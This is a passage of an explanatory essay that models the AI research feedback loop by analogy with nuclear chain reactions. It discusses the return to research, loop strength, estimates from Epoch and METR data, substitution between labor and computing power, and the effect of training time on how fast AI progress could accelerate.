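The derivation requires the whole of each software gain to return as research effort, whereas Burtsev allows part of it to be lost. It also requires λ and β to stay constant, which makes r the same at every software level, so a loop that starts above one stays there. In Burtsev's model, the gain and the hardening can both change as capability rises, so his number describes only the current state of the loop. A value above one means that small leads are growing now, but he warns that this does not imply endless growth. In his simulations the number eventually falls below one because he assumes a limit that research can approach but not pass.

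The derivation also relies on A measuring research output, and Ord shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for chess players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Physicists do not face this choice with neutrons because they can count them.

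Burtsev uses r for baseline research productivity and λ for the rate written above as s.

### The growth rate multiplies as well

The growth rate of software and a small percentage lead rise and fall by the same factor, so either can serve as the counterpart of the neutron population. Suppose that the leading company always stays one week ahead of its rival, which goes through exactly the same stages a week later. The leader's percentage lead is then whatever percentage software gains in a week, so if the growth rate doubles, the lead doubles too.

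*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a sustained proportional rise in the growth rate of AI technology as that technology improves. In its model, AI never takes over every research task, and the outcome depends on the smaller of two returns, one to the efficiency of AI and the other to the range of tasks it can do. If the smaller return is one, the growth rate settles at a positive constant, and if it is larger than one, the technology reaches infinity at a finite date.

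The research equation shows how much the growth rate changes each time software doubles. Since it is proportional to A^(λ−β), doubling A multiplies it by 2^(λ−β). And since β is λ/r, this is

growth-rate multiplier per software doubling = 2^(λ(1 − 1/r))

The time each doubling takes equals the time the previous one took divided by this factor. With λ = 1 and r = 1.5, the factor is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the one before.

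In Tadepalli's related result for research effort, each extra 1 percent of cumulative research, excluding duplicated work, changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, where r is the smaller of his two returns. Doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1). The table applies both formulas with λ = 1.

| r | Growth rate after software doubles | Length of the next doubling | Growth rate after cumulative research doubles |
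|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 times | 135% | 0.81 times |
| 1 | the same | 100% | the same |
| 1.5 | 1.26 times | 79% | 1.41 times |
| 3 | 1.59 times | 63% | 4 times |

The lengths for 0.7 and 3 match those in Forethought's examples. The last column changes faster than the second because, when r is 3, each doubling of research doubles software three times, and 1.59 cubed is about 4.

A k of 3 would triple the number of neutrons in each generation, but an r of 3 less than doubles the growth rate each time software doubles. This is because twice as much software supplies only twice as much research effort, and rising difficulty offsets some of the benefit. As r becomes very large, the multiplier on the growth rate approaches 2^λ, where λ is at most one. Duplicated research lowers λ, which reduces the multiplier. If λ is 0.5, an r of 3 gives a multiplier of 1.26, the same as an r of 1.5 when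 λ is 1.

The expression 1 − 1/r also has a counterpart in reactor physics, where operators often describe a reactor by its *reactivity*, (k − 1)/k, or 1 − 1/k. DOE explains it as the gain or loss in neutrons over one generation, as a fraction of the new generation. Reactivity is about 0.002 when k is 1.002 and about −0.002 when k is 0.998. For software, 1 − 1/r is the fraction of the feedback that remains after subtracting the effect of difficulty. Two thirds remains when r is 3 and one third when r is 1.5. When r is 0.7, the effect of difficulty exceeds the feedback by 43 percent.

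### Exponential neutrons and hyperbolic software

If k stays above one, the neutron population grows exponentially. With k at 1.1, for example, it doubles about every 7.3 generations whether it begins with a thousand neutrons or a billion, and the generations do not get shorter as the population grows.

The growth rate rises by the same factor at each software doubling, just as the number of neutrons rises by the same factor in each generation. But software doublings, unlike neutron generations, don't take a fixed amount of time, because a higher growth rate makes the next doubling come sooner.

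The result is *hyperbolic growth*, in which the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining before a finite date. Singular growth takes this form in the research equation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same term for the case where r exceeds one, and notes that Tom Davidson had called it a "software-only singularity".

The table compares exponential growth with the earlier example, which starts at the same rate but reaches infinity after two years (λ = 1, β = 0.5).

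| Time | Growth rate, r = 2 | Software level, r = 2 | Software level, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% a year | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | 200% a year | 4 | 2.7 |
| 18 months | 400% a year | 16 | 4.5 |
| 21 months | 800% a year | 64 | 5.8 |

Each time the remaining time halves, the growth rate doubles and software becomes four times as good. After a year the two paths are still fairly close, but nine months later one is eleven times as high as the other. The research equation assumes that each improvement starts helping with research immediately, which allows the doublings to become as short as the mathematics requires.

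The same feature makes a slowdown gentler when r is below one, because slower progress also postpones the next increase in difficulty. Software growth therefore declines more gradually than the neutron population in a subcritical reactor, which falls exponentially. With λ at 1 and β at 2, a growth rate that starts at 100 percent a year falls to 50 percent after one year but takes nine years to fall to 10 percent, by which time software is ten times better.

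Applied to AI research, the word "subcritical" therefore suggests too sudden an end and "supercritical" too mild a rise. A chain reaction with k above one never reaches infinity in finite time, even in an idealized model with unlimited fuel.

### Speed is not a sign of criticality

In Burtsev's equation for a head start, v multiplies both the gain and the hardening. Extra chips or staff therefore make leads grow or fade faster but don't change the ratio between the two, unless they also change the gain or the hardening. For example, more chips might let a company test AI-written research that it would otherwise have to ignore.

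Burtsev concludes that the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether a loop has passed the threshold. A well-funded company can improve its software quickly with r below one, and a company whose r has just passed one may be improving slowly. Likewise, a subcritical reactor with a strong outside neutron source can be more active than one that has only just become supercritical.

Near the threshold, it may be hard to tell whether r is above or below 1. If λ is 1 and r is 1.05, then after ten software doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, the growth rate is only 39 percent higher than at the start. If r is instead 0.95, the growth rate is 31 percent lower. Ordinary changes in hiring or spending could easily hide either trend.

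Burtsev therefore argues that observers should try to measure the gain and the hardening across successive development cycles instead of relying on how fast a benchmark score is rising. This seems right for judging whether r is above or below one, but the current growth rate may matter more to someone who wants to know how much AI will change in the next year.

### Several companies at once

The analysis so far assumes that each company works alone. Burtsev also considers companies that benefit from one another's progress, and finds that the group can be above the threshold even when every member is below it.

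Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each company's lead also adds to the other's research with a strength of 0.4 on the same scale. If both are 1 percent ahead of where they would otherwise be, each gains 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1, for every unit that difficulty takes away. The shared lead therefore grows, although either company's lead would die out in isolation. For larger groups, Burtsev arranges these strengths in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue, which plays the same role as the 1.1 here.

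Two subcritical pieces of uranium can also form a supercritical pair if they are close enough together. A neutron that leaks from one piece is lost to that piece, but it may cause a fission in the other.

The result depends on what the companies share. In Burtsev's model, one company's progress makes the other's research more productive without using up any of the other's easy improvements. That could describe a company that rents a rival's AI systems to do its own research, but it doesn't fit a company that copies its rival's algorithms well, since the company can no longer discover the improvements it has copied. If two companies immediately copied everything from each other, they would have the same software level. The research equation would then apply to their combined chips, and r would still be λ/β.

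Burtsev simulated an open research community and a global competition between blocs. He gave the competitors 50 percent more research effort, and they reached artificial general intelligence first. The open community went from there to superintelligence faster, in about 2.8 years compared with 4.5. But he also gave the open community a feedback delay half as long, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from sharing. He chose all of these settings for illustration.

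### The correspondence in full

Both r and k have a threshold at one because that is where a gain exactly replaces a loss. The baseline pace of research does not move this threshold, just as the time between neutron generations does not change k. But the quantity that multiplies is different, so people would see software behave differently from a neutron population both above and below one.

| | Chain reaction | AI software research |
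|---|---|---|
| What multiplies | Number of neutrons | A small percentage lead, or the growth rate of software |
| Gain | Neutrons produced by fission | Faster progress from more AI research, λ |
| Loss | Absorption and leakage | Slower progress as improvements get harder, β |
| Ratio | k | r = λ/β |
| Ratio below one | Neutrons die out exponentially | Growth rate falls, but software keeps improving |
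| Ratio equal to one | Neutrons hold steady | Growth rate holds steady and software grows exponentially |
| Ratio above one | Neutrons grow exponentially | Growth rate rises and software grows hyperbolically |
| No effect on the threshold | Starting number of neutrons, time between generations | Number of chips, baseline productivity of research |

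## How much of each gain returns as research

Several published estimates of r are above one, the level at which progress is supposed to speed up by itself, and AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. Yet no explosion has begun, probably because r describes only half of the loop. It relates software progress to research effort, and people directed nearly all of the effort in the data behind those estimates. For the loop to sustain itself, better software must also return as more research effort, and so far only part of each gain does.

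Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company hands a growing share of AI development to its Claude models but has no model that can design and build its successor unaided. Anthropic also judged Claude Opus 5 to be "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

### Leakage

Physicists often write k as the product of two factors. The first is the value k would have in an infinite block of the same material, from which no neutron could escape. The second is the fraction of neutrons that do not leak out of the real block.

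In the steady reactor that DOE describes, 140 of 1,040 fast neutrons escape, as do 100 of the 720 that remain after slowing. The fraction that stays in is 900/1,040 × 620/720, or about 0.75. Since k is one with this leakage, it would be about 1.34 in an infinitely large block of the same material, where no neutrons could escape and the reaction would grow.

A software loop in which AI does all the research is like the endless block, because the whole of each gain returns as research effort. In any other case, let s be the share that returns: when software improves by 1 percent, research effort rises by s percent. The speedup from extra research is then s × λ percent instead of λ percent, while β stays the same. Progress accelerates only if s × λ is larger than β, so the number to compare with one is

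loop strength = s × λ/β = s × r

Suppose r is 1.5 and the share of each gain that returns as research is 0.4. Doubling software then raises research effort by 32 percent, but effort must rise by 59 percent to keep software growing at the same rate. The loop strength is 0.6, so progress slows unless people or new chips make up the difference. With r at 1.5, the loop reaches the threshold when two thirds of each gain returns.

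Gains in software can be lost before they speed up further research. Better software may make a chatbot more useful to customers without making it a better researcher, or it may speed up programming while researchers still wait for experiments to finish. It may also improve only one part of a process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary algorithms whose computing requirements add together. If each uses half the total computation and AI can improve only one, the total can never fall by more than half.

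AI could become much better at optimizing algorithms, where a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the software loop needs only the abilities that help with research, so AI research could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed little. Gains that go to customers can still return later as money for chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this wider economic loop to its model.

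### A first estimate of loop strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the three factors in their version of the threshold. One is the return to R&D (λ/β), and the other two together give the share of each gain that returns as research.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests of AI models. Their estimates are:

| Factor | How they estimate it | Value |
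|---|---|---|
| Return to R&D | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so ln 3 / ln 3 | 1 |
| Capability gained from efficiency | Index points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation | 6.5 |
| Research effort gained from capability | Proportional rise in effort per index point | Unknown |

At the middle value, doubling the computation used in training adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, because either change doubles what a company can get out of a training run.

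The last factor is unknown, but the product reaches one when that factor is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Progress would therefore sustain itself if each additional index point made AI research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

They then made a rough estimate of the actual figure. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that the newer Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimate is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point.

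Cunningham and colleagues compare this 9 percent with the 15 percent threshold. Multiplying the three factors gives the loop strength:

1 × 6.5 × 0.087 ≈ 0.56

The loop strength is about 0.6, well below the threshold of one. To reach that threshold over the same 16 points, the staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive, rather than four times.

Two of the co-authors work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In a note for METR (2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

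### What an index point measures

A single test of AI ability is useful for only a few years, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index joins 41 tests into one scale by using models scored on more than one of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

Each model has a capability, C, and each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

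expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The test's slope determines how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

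The size of a point is a convention. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had put them 40 points apart instead of 20, a doubling of training computation would be worth nine points rather than 4.5 and the threshold would be about 7.5 percent per point, but the loop strength would still be 0.56.

More seriously, equal steps on the index need not be equally useful for research. The formula only makes them equal in their effect on test scores. Going from 160 to 170 might let AI take over whole research projects, or it might only make AI better at problems it already handles well.

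The value of 6.5 fits the recent trend fairly well. It implies that the best score should rise 16 to 18 points a year if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training computation grows four- to fivefold, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Epoch AI found that it rose 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. Models without this feature improved by six points a year.

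### Newer models

Scores have risen since Cunningham and colleagues made their estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, at 174, which is above the trend for earlier reasoning models. They noted that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that Claude Fable 5.2 was only one data point.

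A higher index score changes the estimate of loop strength only if someone also measures the change in research productivity. The same five-point gain would make research about 2.2 times as productive at the threshold, but only about 1.5 times as productive at the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated.

It is also unclear which abilities should count. Lee reported separate scores for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Under the scoring method then in use, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A calibration for AI research might give programming more weight than mathematics, or need tests of research judgment that are not in the index.

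Epoch AI changed its scoring method in November 2026, which moved recent models' scores by about one point on average. The new method can't handle perfect scores directly, so it lowers them to 99.9 percent. Tim H (2026) criticized this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A perfect score shows that a model exceeds the level of a test but not by how much, so the choice of cutoff can affect the model's place on the scale.

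### How far to trust the estimate

The fourfold gain in productivity is probably the weakest number in the calibration. It comes from a survey of the company's own staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It is also a figure for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is for Claude Opus 4.8. If Claude Mythos Preview is the more capable model, the gain per point is less than 9 percent.

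Even if each employee really were four times as productive, research as a whole would not be, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a leading model. If labor also accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60 percent.

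Estimates of this conversion differ widely. Anthropic estimated that it would need a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed, to double its overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about fivefold, as long as the gain is equivalent to the same staff working five times as fast. By that estimate, a fourfold gain of that kind would already have nearly doubled the rate of progress.

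The loop strength changes a great deal if one number changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Original calibration | 0.56 |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| Labor is only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

The twofold gain is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. The tenfold rate of algorithmic progress is the highest published estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list. It covers all stages of training, whereas their threefold rate covers only the first and largest stage.

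The estimate is also an average over 16 points, while the threshold concerns the latest point. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the recent figure would be 17 percent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The current loop strength could therefore be above or below 1, even if the average is 0.6.

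They suggest another way to find the missing factor that doesn't need surveys. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the fraction it spends on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. Earlier research on the trade-off between better models and more copies of them implies that multiplying this fraction by 0.15 to 0.3 gives the gain per index point. With the other two factors as before, the loop strength is about one to two times the spending fraction, so it would reach one when running AI researchers took up between half and all of the research budget.

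No company publishes the fraction of each gain that returns as research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for programming had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at no more than 1 percent, but it could now be large or still small.

### Feedback below the threshold

A loop strength of 0.6 can still have a large effect. Suppose that a company permanently increases its outside research effort, meaning its staff and its chips for experiments, by 1 percent. Its software eventually becomes better than it would have been, and this supplies another 0.6 percent of effort. That effort improves the software again and supplies another 0.36 percent, and so on. The total is

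1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

The company ends up with two and a half times the benefit it would have had without feedback. A subcritical reactor multiplies neutrons from an outside source by the same formula, 1/(1 − k). Physicists call this process *subcritical multiplication*.

The formula also applies to the growth rate. Let h be the growth rate of outside effort and g the growth rate of software. Total research effort then grows at h + s × g, and steady growth requires

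λ × (h + s × g) = β × g

Solving for g gives

g = r × h / (1 − loop strength)

Without feedback, software would grow at r × h, so the loop again multiplies progress by 1/(1 − loop strength).

| Loop strength | Eventual growth of software, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

A company whose loop strength rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would eventually double its rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Sustaining that rate would require outside effort to keep growing. If hiring and chip purchases stopped, software would keep improving, but more and more slowly. A steady neutron source keeps a subcritical reactor at a steady level, but the counterpart of that source in AI research is the growth of outside effort, not its amount.

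The full effect takes time to build up. If λ and r are both one and outside effort triples every year, a loop of strength 0.6 that starts suddenly would make progress about 1.7 times as fast after one year and 2.1 times as fast after two, eventually approaching 2.5 times.

This makes it hard to infer the loop strength from faster progress. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, mostly because AI helped human researchers.

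In the simple model, a doubling could come from a loop of strength 0.5 that has had its full effect, one of strength 0.6 about 20 months after it started, or one of strength above 1 that started recently. The finding is good evidence that a substantial part of each gain now returns as research, but it doesn't show whether the loop's strength has passed the threshold of 1.

### Critical mass and the number of chips

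A larger sphere of uranium loses a smaller fraction of its neutrons because doubling the radius gives it eight times as much fuel but only four times as much surface for neutrons to escape through. The *critical mass* is the amount of fuel at which k reaches one. Adding more of the same fuel increases the fraction of neutrons that stay in, but doesn't change the value k would have in an infinitely large block.

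Adding chips doesn't raise r in the basic model, because it doesn't change λ or β. If AI does all the research and r is 0.8, a company can't reach the threshold by buying chips, just as adding fuel can't produce a self-sustaining chain reaction if k would be below one even in an infinitely large block of fuel.

While people still do part of the research, more chips may raise the share of each gain that returns as research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assume that an AI can completely replace a person, so they add the number of human researchers to the number of AI researchers that the chips can run.

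Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. A 1 percent improvement in software adds ten AI researchers, which is 0.5 percent of the total, so the share of each gain that returns as research is 0.5. If r is 1.5, the loop strength is 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. If the company doubles its chips for AI researchers, it can run 2,000 of these researchers, the share rises to two thirds, and the loop strength reaches one. Under these assumptions, the number of chips needed to run 2,000 AI researchers is analogous to a critical mass.

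Better software has the same effect here as more chips. Software still improves below the threshold, and once it has doubled, the original chips can run 2,000 AI researchers. With λ at one, the growth rate falls by about 5 percent up to that point and then starts to rise. The loop crosses the threshold on its own, which a block of uranium cannot do because it can't add to its own fuel. So a low loop strength may be only temporary if AI can do everything human researchers do and r is above one.

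### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli questions whether researchers can be added up in this way, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to many copies of a weak AI system.

His model therefore has separate returns to capability and efficiency. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a fixed amount of computing power. Research needs every task, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

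Efficiency alone can't keep progress accelerating, because people remain a bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do. With Tadepalli's baseline figure for how well tasks substitute for each other, if AI can do half of them, even unlimited AI labor makes research only about six times as productive as people working alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough to raise this limit.

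Capability is not enough either, because a fixed number of chips can do only a fixed amount of work unless software becomes more efficient. If the people can do the work of 1,000 researchers and the chips can do the work of another 1,000, together they can't do the work of more than 2,000, even if AI learns to do every task.

An explosion requires both returns to be above one. The return to efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labor. Tadepalli estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives a return of 1.07. At that return, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed.

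The return to capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. One estimate uses METR's *time horizon*, which is the number of hours a skilled person needs for a task that an AI model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The estimate attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. The lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test suggest that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return is 3.45.

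The capability estimate depends heavily on how well those 96 tasks represent research at an AI company. If more of a company's work consists of very long projects, doubling the time horizon automates less of it.

Tadepalli tested both estimates by drawing 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges that he considered consistent with the evidence. The results were:

| Returns above one | Share of draws |
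|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. At the baseline, lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model, no matter how fast capability improved.

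Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate. In one, based on the falling price of using models at a fixed level of ability, efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. In another, it grows only about 9 percent a year. This lower estimate excludes improvements whose benefits depend on the scale of training, which account for most of the measured gain between 2012 and 2023. When the draws are ranked by efficiency progress, none in the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

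The loop strength of 0.6 and Tadepalli's 1.07 describe different periods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much of each gain has been returning as research since early 2025, while Tadepalli asks what happens eventually, as AI takes over nearly all research tasks. Both could be right if the loop is below one now and AI continues to take over tasks quickly.

### Experiments that need computing power

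Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments use. Whitfill and Wu study what happens when research needs both labor and computing power for experiments. The outcome depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Enough extra labor can make up for a fixed supply of computing power if σ is above one, but the fixed supply eventually limits research if σ is below one.

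The table shows how much research gets done as AI labor grows while computing power for experiments stays fixed. It starts with equal weight on labor and computing power.

| AI labor | Research effort, σ = 0.5 | Research effort, σ = 1 | Research effort, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |
| Needed for an explosion | β below zero | r above 2 | r above 1 |

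When σ is 2, almost all of each gain eventually returns as research effort, so r alone determines the outcome. When σ is 1, half of each gain returns, so an explosion requires r above 2. When σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research proceeds, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

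When σ is 0.5, the loop strength falls as AI labor grows. Half of each gain returns as research at first, but this share shrinks as labor becomes plentiful. With r at 5, the loop strength starts at 2.5 and drops to one by the time AI labor has quadrupled. Progress would accelerate for a while and then slow, even though r stayed at 5.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labor can replace computing power fairly easily.

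They then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive, even as computing power became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

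Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power over time, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. As they acknowledge, this effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, and the −0.10 could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. The 2.58 also depends on how they calculated the price of computing power, and a different method gave 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below one, although too close to one for the difference to be detectable in the data.

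Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argue that a software explosion is possible, have answered the objection about computing power by saying that AI researchers could learn more from the same chips. The researchers could choose and design experiments more carefully and run more of them at a small scale, and more efficient algorithms would make each experiment need less computing power.

This reply works best if small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models. If they don't, more efficient algorithms may not help much. Whitfill and Wu point out that an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result makes experiments more powerful, but it also makes the largest models more powerful by the same factor. So a company that has to test ideas at the size of its largest models can't run more tests than before.

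Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the estimates of σ inconclusive. They suggested that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

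## How long one trip round the loop takes

Two chain reactions with the same k can grow at very different speeds, because k is the ratio of one generation's size to the previous one's, however long a generation lasts. The returns to software research, r, have no unit of time either. In both cases, the speed depends on the *generation time*, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In a reactor, a trip runs from a neutron to its successors, and in AI research it runs from an improvement to the better research it makes possible.

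### Prompt and delayed neutrons

A neutron population grows by a fraction k − 1 in each generation. When k is close to one, this gives

growth rate ≈ (k − 1) / generation time

More than 99 percent of the neutrons from fission are *prompt*, meaning they emerge almost as soon as the nucleus splits. In a pile of uranium and graphite, a prompt neutron bounces around for roughly a thousandth of a second before a nucleus absorbs it. The other 0.65 percent or so are *delayed*. They come from radioactive fragments of the split nucleus, some of which release a neutron when they decay, about 13 seconds after the split on average.

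Only 0.65 percent of the neutrons are delayed, but they account for nearly all of the average generation time. Their 13-second wait adds about 0.085 seconds to the average, which is about 85 times as long as a prompt generation.

Delayed neutrons greatly slowed the growth of the reaction in Chicago Pile-1, the reactor that Enrico Fermi tested in 1942. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium out of the pile, k was about 1.0006. If every neutron had been prompt, the growth rate would have been 0.0006/0.001, or 60 percent per second, and the reaction would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. With delayed neutrons included, the formula gives 0.7 percent per second and a doubling time of about 100 seconds.

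The measurements were close to this. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reported that the intensity doubled about every minute with the cadmium out. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the first run as doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. With prompt neutrons alone, the same rise would have taken about 16 seconds.

### Why people can control a reactor

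The reaction in the pile grew slowly because prompt neutrons could not sustain it without the delayed ones. The multiplication factor for prompt neutrons alone was 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994. A single delayed neutron therefore started a chain that died out within a second or so, after about 170 neutrons. The fissions in that chain left radioactive fragments that released about 1.1 delayed neutrons, on average 13 seconds later, so the reaction grew by about 10 percent every 13 seconds.

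The pile's intensity rose slowly enough to give the operators time to act. It took about four hours to double when a control rod was one centimeter past the critical position, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the United States Government's official account of the bomb project. Fermi wrote that an operator could hold the pile steady without automatic controls by moving a rod a centimeter or two every so often, mostly to make up for changes in atmospheric pressure.

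Above a k of about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, a condition called *prompt criticality*, so the 13-second wait no longer limits growth. At a k of 1.0165, the same pile would multiply its neutrons by about 20,000 every second, far too fast for anyone to push in a rod. Raising k by one percentage point has a modest effect on each generation, but here it would cut the time available to respond from minutes to a fraction of a second.

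### Training a successor

In one trip round the software loop, researchers have an idea, test it in experiments, train a new model that uses it, and put that model to work on research. Some improvements skip the training step. Ord gives the example of a better scaffold, which can take seconds to design. A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. He says better pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, but that belongs to a hardware loop.

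In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson put the training time for a leading model at roughly three months and the gap between successive leading models at roughly one to two years. These figures are from March 2025 and could be well out of date. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their current generation times.

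Writing for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that training time would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it, because better software also makes training faster. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could use the whole gain to train a more capable model in the same time, or it could finish training in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for capability.

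Like the shrinking doublings in the toy model, training runs that keep getting shorter by the same percentage have a finite total length. If the first run takes two months and each later run is 10 percent shorter, all the runs together take less than 20 months. Eth and Davidson also point out that today's training times are partly a choice, because companies weigh the value of finishing early against the price of computing power. Very fast progress would make finishing early more valuable.

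### The cost of retraining

Shortening training runs uses up some of the software gains that would otherwise speed up research. Davidson's central estimate is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. This corresponds to an r of 1.25 if no research is duplicated. With retraining, doubling the overall pace also requires halving the length of a training run, which takes one more doubling of efficiency, so the pace doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

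Retraining makes acceleration only about 20 percent slower, but the effect is larger when acceleration would otherwise be extreme. For example, if one software doubling were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model that starts when AI takes over the research, with software already doubling roughly every month. One version applies each new algorithm immediately. In the other, the company uses half its computing power to find better algorithms and half to retrain its AI continuously. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity.

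| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 30 days | Retraining, first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

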